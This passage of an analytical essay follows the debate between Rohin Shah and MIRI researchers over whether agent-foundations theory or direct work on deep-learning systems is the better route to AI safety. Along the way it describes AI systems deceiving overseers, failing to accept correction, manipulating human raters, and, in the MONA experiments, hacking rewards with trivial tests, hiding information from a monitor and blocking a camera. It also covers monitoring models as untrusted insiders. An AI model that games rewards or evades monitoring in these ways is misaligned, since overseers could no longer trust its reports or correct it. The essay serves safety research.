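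Shah made the same exception for some of MIRI's work. One of MIRI's examples of deconfusion concerns the old remark that people could just unplug a dangerous AGI. Clearing up that confusion is directly about AGI safety and therefore one level away, and Shah called it "important and great" that someone had done so. He had the impression that MIRI's current technical research was further away. Rob Bensinger's reply to Rice suggests how that research might still matter. Bensinger expected that using mathematics to understand reasoning would also improve people's informal descriptions of it, and that they would find they had been thinking with some of the wrong high-level concepts. He added that it's hard to say what becoming less confused will look like while one is still confused. Shah's exception covers such a discovery if safety researchers use the faulty concept on real systems, but Bensinger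 gave no example of this.

John Wentworth aimed for a theory that can analyse any agent, which would connect theory to deep-learning systems more directly. If he succeeded, researchers could apply the theory to a trained system without first changing their methods. He thought that success would be enough to make this kind of research the top priority in AI safety, though he didn't think the case for the research depended on it.

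Vanessa Kosoy suggested sorting theoretical work by the strength of the safety guarantee it could give. Her Plan A has a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm and a proof that the algorithm is aligned, or at least theoretical and empirical support as solid as cryptography's. In Plan B, the proof covers only an impractical algorithm, and informal arguments and experiments suggest that a practical one is equally aligned. Her precedent is Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards that provably converges. Deep Q-learning, the practical version for neural networks, was designed by analogy with it and has no known guarantee. Plan C uses theory to rigorously describe every possible type of failure, and relies on informal and empirical arguments that a particular algorithm avoids them. Kosoy thought a sane civilisation would wait for Plan A, but that ours should take the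 best plan available before competing projects become too dangerous to ignore.

Shah was more optimistic about these plans than about MIRI's research, because all three are about the AI system that people eventually build. So he did not object to mathematics in general, or even to a theory that falls short of a proof about the practical system. He worried that MIRI's approach was indirect, since a better understanding of reasoning was supposed to help somebody carry out a plan like Kosoy's later on. Kosoy replied that her programme did need several of MIRI's topics. She said that human values are probably "embedded" to some extent, and that an AI needs counterfactuals to translate what its user knows into its own point of view. Reflection, a system's reasoning about itself, also matters if high capability requires it. But she agreed that a high-level plan is important for directing the research.

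### Whether the theory has to stay imprecise

Shah framed his disagreement with Demski as whether any theory of rationality is precise enough to support hierarchies of abstraction. He guessed that none is, and supposed that Demski would guess that one is. Demski agreed that this was the crux. Earlier in the exchange, however, Shah had withdrawn the word "crux" for a closely related question, whether rationality has a theory anything like the theory of evolution. A yes would have changed his views significantly, but it would not have persuaded him that extra work on MIRI's agenda was the better use of effort.

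Filan was the most hopeful about precision. He expected a theory of bounded rationality (rationality with limited computing power) to be about as neat as electromagnetism, though even electromagnetism can't be applied without measurements of particular materials. When Demski pressed him, he was unsure whether the theory would end up closer to electromagnetism or to population genetics, which is mathematical but relies on simplified models and inputs that are hard to measure. Demski doubted that it could be as neat as physics. He argued that a theory realistic enough to distinguish fast programs from slow ones has to depend on the hardware, and that even AIXI depends heavily on the choice of programming language.

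Kosoy argued that nobody should expect a theory to be simpler than the description of what it covers. No simple equation describes Africa's coastline, because Africa is one arbitrary possible continent, but the physics of planets can be fairly simple. A human brain is similarly one arbitrary case of intelligence, so its messiness doesn't rule out a simple theory of intelligence in general.

She compared such a theory to complexity theory, which classifies problems by how hard they are to compute. Knowing a problem's class doesn't give programmers the best algorithm, but it shows what they can hope to achieve. If the time needed grows exponentially, for instance, they can solve only small inputs or special cases. Her model for safety was cryptography. She suggested that someone in the 1960s could have called it a messy practical subject in which theory was nearly useless. Cryptographers now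 base the security of many different protocols on a few well-studied conjectures, which they can't prove but have good reason to believe, and engineers then check that a real system meets the assumptions.

Another commenter answered that better algorithms needn't be simpler, citing matrix multiplication. The obvious method takes a number of steps that grows as *n*³ for *n*-by-*n* matrices. Methods that grow as about *n*^2.8 are more complicated, and those near *n*^2.4 are much more so. Kosoy replied that the simple method is good enough for most practical uses, and that a theory can explain how hard a problem is even if the best solution is ugly. Ngo questioned how useful a general theory of intelligence would be. An abstract theory of evolution can predict that species adapt faster when they reproduce sexually, but it won't help anybody build a better bird. He expected a general theory of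 intelligence to yield equally bland conclusions, such as that agents do worse when other agents oppose them.

Cryptography is the best precedent anyone offered for MIRI's side, since its theory reaches systems that people use. But cryptographers design their protocols so that the proofs apply, and developers don't design trained networks this way. In his notes, Rice saw the same gap and proposed a fourth premise for Shah, that even a precise theory is hard to extend to AI systems built without it. He wasn't sure whether Shah believed this. Shah had come close to it when he said that he would probably expect people to need the results directly in building an AI, and that informing existing efforts wouldn't be enough.

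### Ngo's change of mind

The argument resumed in August 2025 in the comments on *Agent foundations*, an essay by Alex Altair, a researcher in the field. Altair describes the work as an attempt to understand something real, agents, using almost entirely mathematical or philosophical methods. He found it hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to his own part of it. A commenter objected at length that without experiments he couldn't tell a useful theory from an elegant but irrelevant one. Altair answered that he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched reality, but that after more than three years he still had no theory with claims strong enough to check.

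Cole Wyeth offered some evidence, which he called "very loose", of a connection to deep learning. He had predicted that large language models, without extra training, would do reasonably well at predicting data from the "universal distribution", the weighting of programs by length that AIXI uses, and he reported that apparently they do. Shah's argument allows rough conclusions like this about a system one step away from the theory, and the result doesn't concern safety.

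The critical comment quoted an old reply by Ngo to someone defending realism about rationality. That person had argued that the astronomers who insisted on simple laws for the planets were wrong about circles but right in spirit. Ngo told him to imagine sociologists studying what makes people happy. Ngo thought those who took an experimental approach would make progress, while the others would write ever more elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications.

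Ngo joined the discussion at least a month after Altair's essay appeared. He wrote that his position had changed "dramatically over the last few years" and that he now basically endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism, though he would have to reread his essay to see how close. He even thought that researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. The comment gives no reasons, so it is weak evidence that a precise theory exists. It also doesn't address Shah's point about how far such a theory would be from a trained network.

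## Whether deep-learning systems can be made safe without a theory of agency

To argue for prosaic alignment, Shah needs reasons to think that direct work on deep-learning systems can succeed, as well as doubts about agent foundations. If direct work were hopeless, even a small chance of finding a useful theory of agency might be the best chance available.

The concepts used in prosaic alignment, though inexact, describe existing systems directly. One example is "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. Nobody can define exactly what the designers want, but researchers can still recognise clear cases, build a system that misbehaves in this way, and check whether a new training method stops it.

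### Gradual progress and researchers who fix things

Shah gave his other reasons in *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from 6 August 2019 with AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. He was still a doctoral student at the time. He guessed that even if the AI safety field vanished, leaving only its past work and some conscientious AI researchers, there was roughly a 90 per cent chance that AI systems would not wipe out humanity by working against it. He thought the number sounded too confident, and he had not adjusted it for other researchers' views.

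Shah's main reason was that he expected progress to be gradual. Developers would build a system twice as capable as a person, then three times, then four. The weaker systems would fail in ways that people survive, and researchers would learn from those failures. He thought that an AI that caused extinction would almost certainly have deceived people first, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier, weaker system hiding information.

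Shah's argument assumes that researchers fix the cause of a failure and don't just cover it up. As evidence, he pointed to the large amount of research that followed when somebody noticed that AI systems treated some people unfairly. Companies kept using the systems during that research, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example shows that researchers respond to a problem they can see. But an unfair system doesn't try to look fair, and companies could release the next system without waiting for the research to succeed. One reader of Shah's newsletter objected that machine learning has a strong culture of applying random fixes until something seems to work. Shah knew that others had this intuition and said he wasn't sure why his own was different.

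Shah called his remaining reasons for optimism sketchier. He expected more capable systems to be easier to understand, because they would use concepts that people also find useful, such as objects, causes and deception. He also doubted that a trained system would divide neatly into a goal and a model of the world, as the classic arguments for catastrophe assume. Training seemed to him to produce a mishmash of rules of thumb. He said this mostly made him less confident in those arguments and didn't give him an argument for safety. He was optimistic even though he thought that AGI, if it came within two decades from roughly current techniques, was 60 to 70 per cent likely to be an inner optimizer.

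Shah also had less faith than MIRI in proofs of safety. It sounded to him as if MIRI wanted to prove that an AI system is aligned or beneficial, though he wasn't certain, and he considered such a proof "basically impossible".

About five months later, Rohin Shah summarised the interview in issue 80 of his newsletter, with a different emphasis. He wrote that most of his optimism came from two general considerations, that the machine-learning community would get warning signs and wouldn't ignore them, and that the arguments for catastrophe weren't watertight. The same issue includes an estimate from Adam Gleave, another researcher whom AI Impacts interviewed. Gleave gave about a 10 per cent chance that the problem is as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view suggests, so that any design not based on mathematical principles is unsafe. Shah broadly agreed with Gleave's interview but gave no estimate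 of his own for this.

### MIRI's case against the default path

In that issue Shah also described what he took to be the main disagreement between MIRI and machine-learning researchers. The researchers expect to try many things until something works, while MIRI expects trial and error to find only solutions that appear to work.

Shah had wondered whether Demski thought current methods were so doomed that an unlikely theory was the only path left. Demski replied that this was "the closest fit", though he also partly agreed with the more hopeful case for theory. He thought people might well create powerful AI "blindly", with enough computing power and tricks, but he considered a better understanding essentially necessary for aligning such a system with high confidence. Shah could accept that and still prefer direct work, since a method that gives only moderate confidence may be better than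 a theory that arrives too late.

Bensinger described more concretely how theory might help. He was replying to another reader rather than Shah, one who had followed the field for a decade without seeing a concrete explanation, and he offered an example he had "just made up". Modern machine learning, he wrote, relies on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's parameters during training, to find systems that optimise well. The resulting systems are complicated, alien and about as hard to understand as they could be. If researchers understood optimisation better, they might leave less of the design to this search and steer the field towards less opaque systems. They could then work out what a system is optimising for and which subjects it is thinking about, and limit how hard it works on each problem.

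Christiano doubted that agent foundations would do more than defer the difficulty unless people planned to avoid large-scale machine learning. Bensinger replied that Soares expected an aligned AGI, if anyone built one, to combine ordinary narrow machine learning with parts that look quite different. Such a design still requires developers to give up much of a method that works very well, and MIRI had no replacement to offer. *Embedded Agency* suggests solving problems by "figuring things out" instead of by massive search, and then asks how to do that for a problem you don't yet know how to solve.

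Yudkowsky argued against current methods in a written discussion with Shah in November 2021. He complained that optimists describe AI help so vaguely that they can imagine something powerful when asked whether it is useful and something weak when asked whether it is safe. Shah responded with specific proposals. An AI assistant could examine a neural network and label its parts in terms people understand. It could also rewrite the network as readable Python code, or search for inputs that make the network behave badly, which developers could then use for further training.

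Yudkowsky said he could produce any number of ideas like these and expected about one in twenty to work. Even if some did, he said, people would have better evidence that a system was planning to kill them but still no way to make it stop. He answered Shah's hope for early warnings similarly, imagining that DeepMind scaled up something like MuZero, a system that learns to plan in games, until it began to manipulate people. The staff might recognise the warning and know that a superficial fix was dangerous, but they would have no real fix, and other developers would be getting closer to building the same thing.

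This objection is stronger than the complaint about careless researchers because it applies even if everyone behaves well. Shah agreed that the situation would be bad if alignment were as difficult as Yudkowsky believed, but he didn't think it was. As a test case, he suggested training an AI to answer messages on the internet, with people rating its replies, and hoping its good behaviour would carry over to far more dangerous work. Yudkowsky expected the system's skill at pursuing goals to carry over, but he expected its "corrigibility" (its willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) to fail. Shah saw no particular reason to expect the system to be safe in that case, but no overwhelming reason to expect disaster either.

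Shah often agreed with Yudkowsky that people would have to solve a given problem to guarantee safety, but not that they were almost certain to die without a solution. He suggested that the disagreement might stem from different views on how much people can learn from systems they can still control. Yudkowsky said that early failures do teach something. The researchers who hoped to make great progress on AI in one summer in the 1950s learned that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to solve it.

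Shah kept asking why a capable system would have a bad goal, and Yudkowsky answered in February 2022. Part of his answer was a worry about inner optimizers, which he supported with the usual comparison to evolution. Training on human ratings is also a problem, because people make systematic mistakes when they judge an AI's behaviour, so a system that learns exactly what earns a high rating also learns that it can earn one by manipulating the raters.

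Christiano had earlier questioned the comparison with evolution, which did nothing to stop creatures' goals from drifting. Developers can test an AI in situations where the intended goal and the likely wrong ones lead to different behaviour, and can supervise it with a system nearly as capable. He thought training an AI to accept correction was more like breeding an animal to be docile than breeding it to care about one precise goal. These points weaken the evolutionary argument but don't address the faulty ratings.

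Yudkowsky didn't expect large models trained on text to learn to reason about engineering as well as a smart human before the world ended, whereas Shah thought such training would eventually achieve this. AI systems now prove major open conjectures, which fits Shah's expectation better, although mathematics differs from engineering and Yudkowsky had allowed that small changes in architecture might make a difference.

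Even if Yudkowsky's objections are correct, they only support the claim that aligning deep-learning systems directly is unpromising, not the claim that a theory of agency would work better. He said he knew of no remedy for training an AI on the wrong task except giving it a task too small to matter.

### A sudden jump in capability

Shah's case depends heavily on gradual progress, as he acknowledged. He told AI Impacts that if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at about 70 per cent or perhaps more. He trusted this number less than his others because he found such a world hard to imagine at all. Together, his estimates suggest how unlikely he thought a jump was. His 90 per cent leaves a total risk of 10 per cent, so if a jump brings a 70 per cent risk, the chance of one can't be more than one in seven, even if all the risk comes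 from a jump.

In issue 80, Shah wrote that most of his reasons for optimism become "quite weak" if there is a jump in AI capabilities. People wouldn't see problems in advance. They might never have a system only somewhat more intelligent than themselves, which they could still understand and use to oversee the next one. Developers would also be more tempted to race, since a small lead might bring a decisive advantage.

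In his exchange with Demski and others, Shah granted that even an imprecise theory can help when people have to get everything right the first time. If they had to do so before a sudden jump, direct work would look worse because it could gather less evidence, but he still wouldn't be convinced that MIRI's strategy was the right one. He gave no reason there, but one follows from his other arguments. A jump takes away evidence that direct work relies on without making a theory of agency more precise or easier to apply to a trained network. It may also leave less time to find such a theory.

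### What direct work became at DeepMind

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan based on this preference. The paper has thirty authors, so it isn't a statement of Shah's personal views, but its assumptions are close to those he gave in 2019. It covers models that learn by gradient descent, up to those that match the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It treats such AI by 2030 as plausible, and therefore favours measures that developers can quickly add to their current methods. It says that some approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but that "it is unclear that they will be ready in time".

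The plan also relies on "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities don't leap ahead when inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. Progress may still be very fast in calendar time, especially if AI automates AI research. Shah had made the same distinction to AI Impacts, preferring the word "gradual" to "slow". Continuity lets developers test their methods on each generation of models and find mistaken assumptions before the next. But if a generation lasts only weeks, they have little time to act on what they find, so the plan may give AI systems more of the safety work.

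"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that does what they want, using AI to help people judge its behaviour. In case that fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring what it does. The paper defines misalignment as an AI "knowingly" causing harm against the developer's intent, and it uses "know" loosely enough to include an instinctive bias. A theorist would want to know what it means for a network to know something, but the plan doesn't need an answer as long as developers can find and correct the behaviour.

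The plan doesn't cover the new risks that a superintelligence would bring, or the arbitrarily capable systems that Yudkowsky was talking about. Shah and his colleagues expect to deal with these later, with better evidence and more capable AI assistance, so the plan doesn't address the objection that evidence from weaker systems will be no use by then.

A smaller project shows what direct research looks like in practice. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, with Shah as senior author, studied reward hacks that take more than one step. They wanted to prevent these even when the people supervising a system can't recognise them. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes what the system learns to maximise at each step *i*:

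$$\text{ordinary training:}\quad r_i + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA:}\quad r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system maximises its current reward plus the rewards it expects later, with γ setting how much the later ones count. MONA leaves out the later rewards. It combines the immediate reward, *r*ᴵ, with an overseer's approval, *r*ᴬ, which is a judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing how the action turns out. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

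In one experiment, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps, first writing tests and then writing a program to pass them. The reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. The model could therefore cheat by choosing test cases that all have the same right answer. If that answer is 0, a program that just prints 0 passes every test.

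Suppose, for illustration, that any valid tests earn 1 point, and that the program then earns an average of 0.5 points against thorough tests and 1 point against trivial ones. Ordinary training counts later rewards in full, so it favours trivial tests, which lead to a total of 2 points rather than 1.5. If only the first step counts, both kinds of test earn 1 point and the incentive to cheat disappears. Any approval for better coverage then favours the thorough tests.

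The researchers trained models with each method, using ten random seeds, and checked the programs against separate high-quality tests. Ordinary training produced poor programs despite high measured rewards. MONA produced much better programs, though its measured rewards were lower. Two other set-ups, in which a model could hide information from a monitor or block a camera, gave similar results.

The team designed these environments to make cheating possible and easy to study, so the experiment is good evidence that the method works as intended but little evidence of how often such hacks would arise elsewhere. MONA can't prevent a hack that takes a single step, such as flattering a user. The system still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, so Yudkowsky's point about faulty ratings stands. MONA may also reduce performance, because the system won't learn good strategies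 that nobody understands. For this reason, the team doesn't recommend it for today's models.

The paper also includes some theory of agents. Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove that ordinary training gives a system an incentive to control all its future rewards, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The theorem applies directly to the training method, though it doesn't guarantee what a trained network will do.

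### MIRI's turn to policy and AI that proves theorems

MIRI had meanwhile given up on finding a technical solution in time. By its own account, it made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, then focused mainly on a new set of engineering-heavy projects from 2017 to 2020. It first cut back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and began moving to governance and public awareness in 2023 (MIRI, 2024). In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI announced that public communication and policy change were now its top priority. It was "increasingly pessimistic" that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development.

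The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI's announcement described them as continuing their work independently. Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy.

MIRI came to share Shah's doubt that the theory would be ready in time, but not his confidence in direct work on deep-learning systems, so it concluded that developers should stop building more capable AI. It now wants an agreement to halt development, which would also weaken Shah's argument about timing, since a long halt would give theorists the time they lack.

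AI might speed up work on a theory of agency. In a 2026 newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described an AI-produced proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which bears on when quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones. The conjecture concerns low-degree polynomials that take bits as inputs and have values between 0 and 1. It holds that if such a polynomial's value varies a good deal, at least one of the bits must substantially influence it. The AI system improved its result twice, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepted the final version.

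This would seriously weaken the claim that the theory will come too late if proving theorems were the only obstacle in agent foundations. But MIRI's central questions also lack exact definitions, which every term in the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture already had. The agent that takes the $5 has a valid proof, which Lean would accept, that it would get nothing by taking the $10. Nobody has a definition of "if I took the $10" that gives sensible answers. Shah made a similar point in issue 80, in response to Christiano's claim that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solved within ten years or shown to be impossible. Shah replied that AI risk isn't a clean problem, because nobody can state it formally without intuitive ideas such as "optimization" or "trying to do something".

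Faster proofs could still help people find the definitions. Researchers in this field often propose a definition, work out what follows from it, and drop it when the results are absurd. AI can probably make working out the consequences much faster, and it may also learn to propose good definitions. But if the aim is to make developers less confused, someone also has to understand the results. Clark notes that AI is producing results that "need to then be understood by humans".

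The same progress also shortens the time available. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that AI systems will automate research and development, including AI development, and that each improvement will speed up the next. AI would then have to speed up work on a theory of agency more than it speeds up AI development for the theory to be finished in time.
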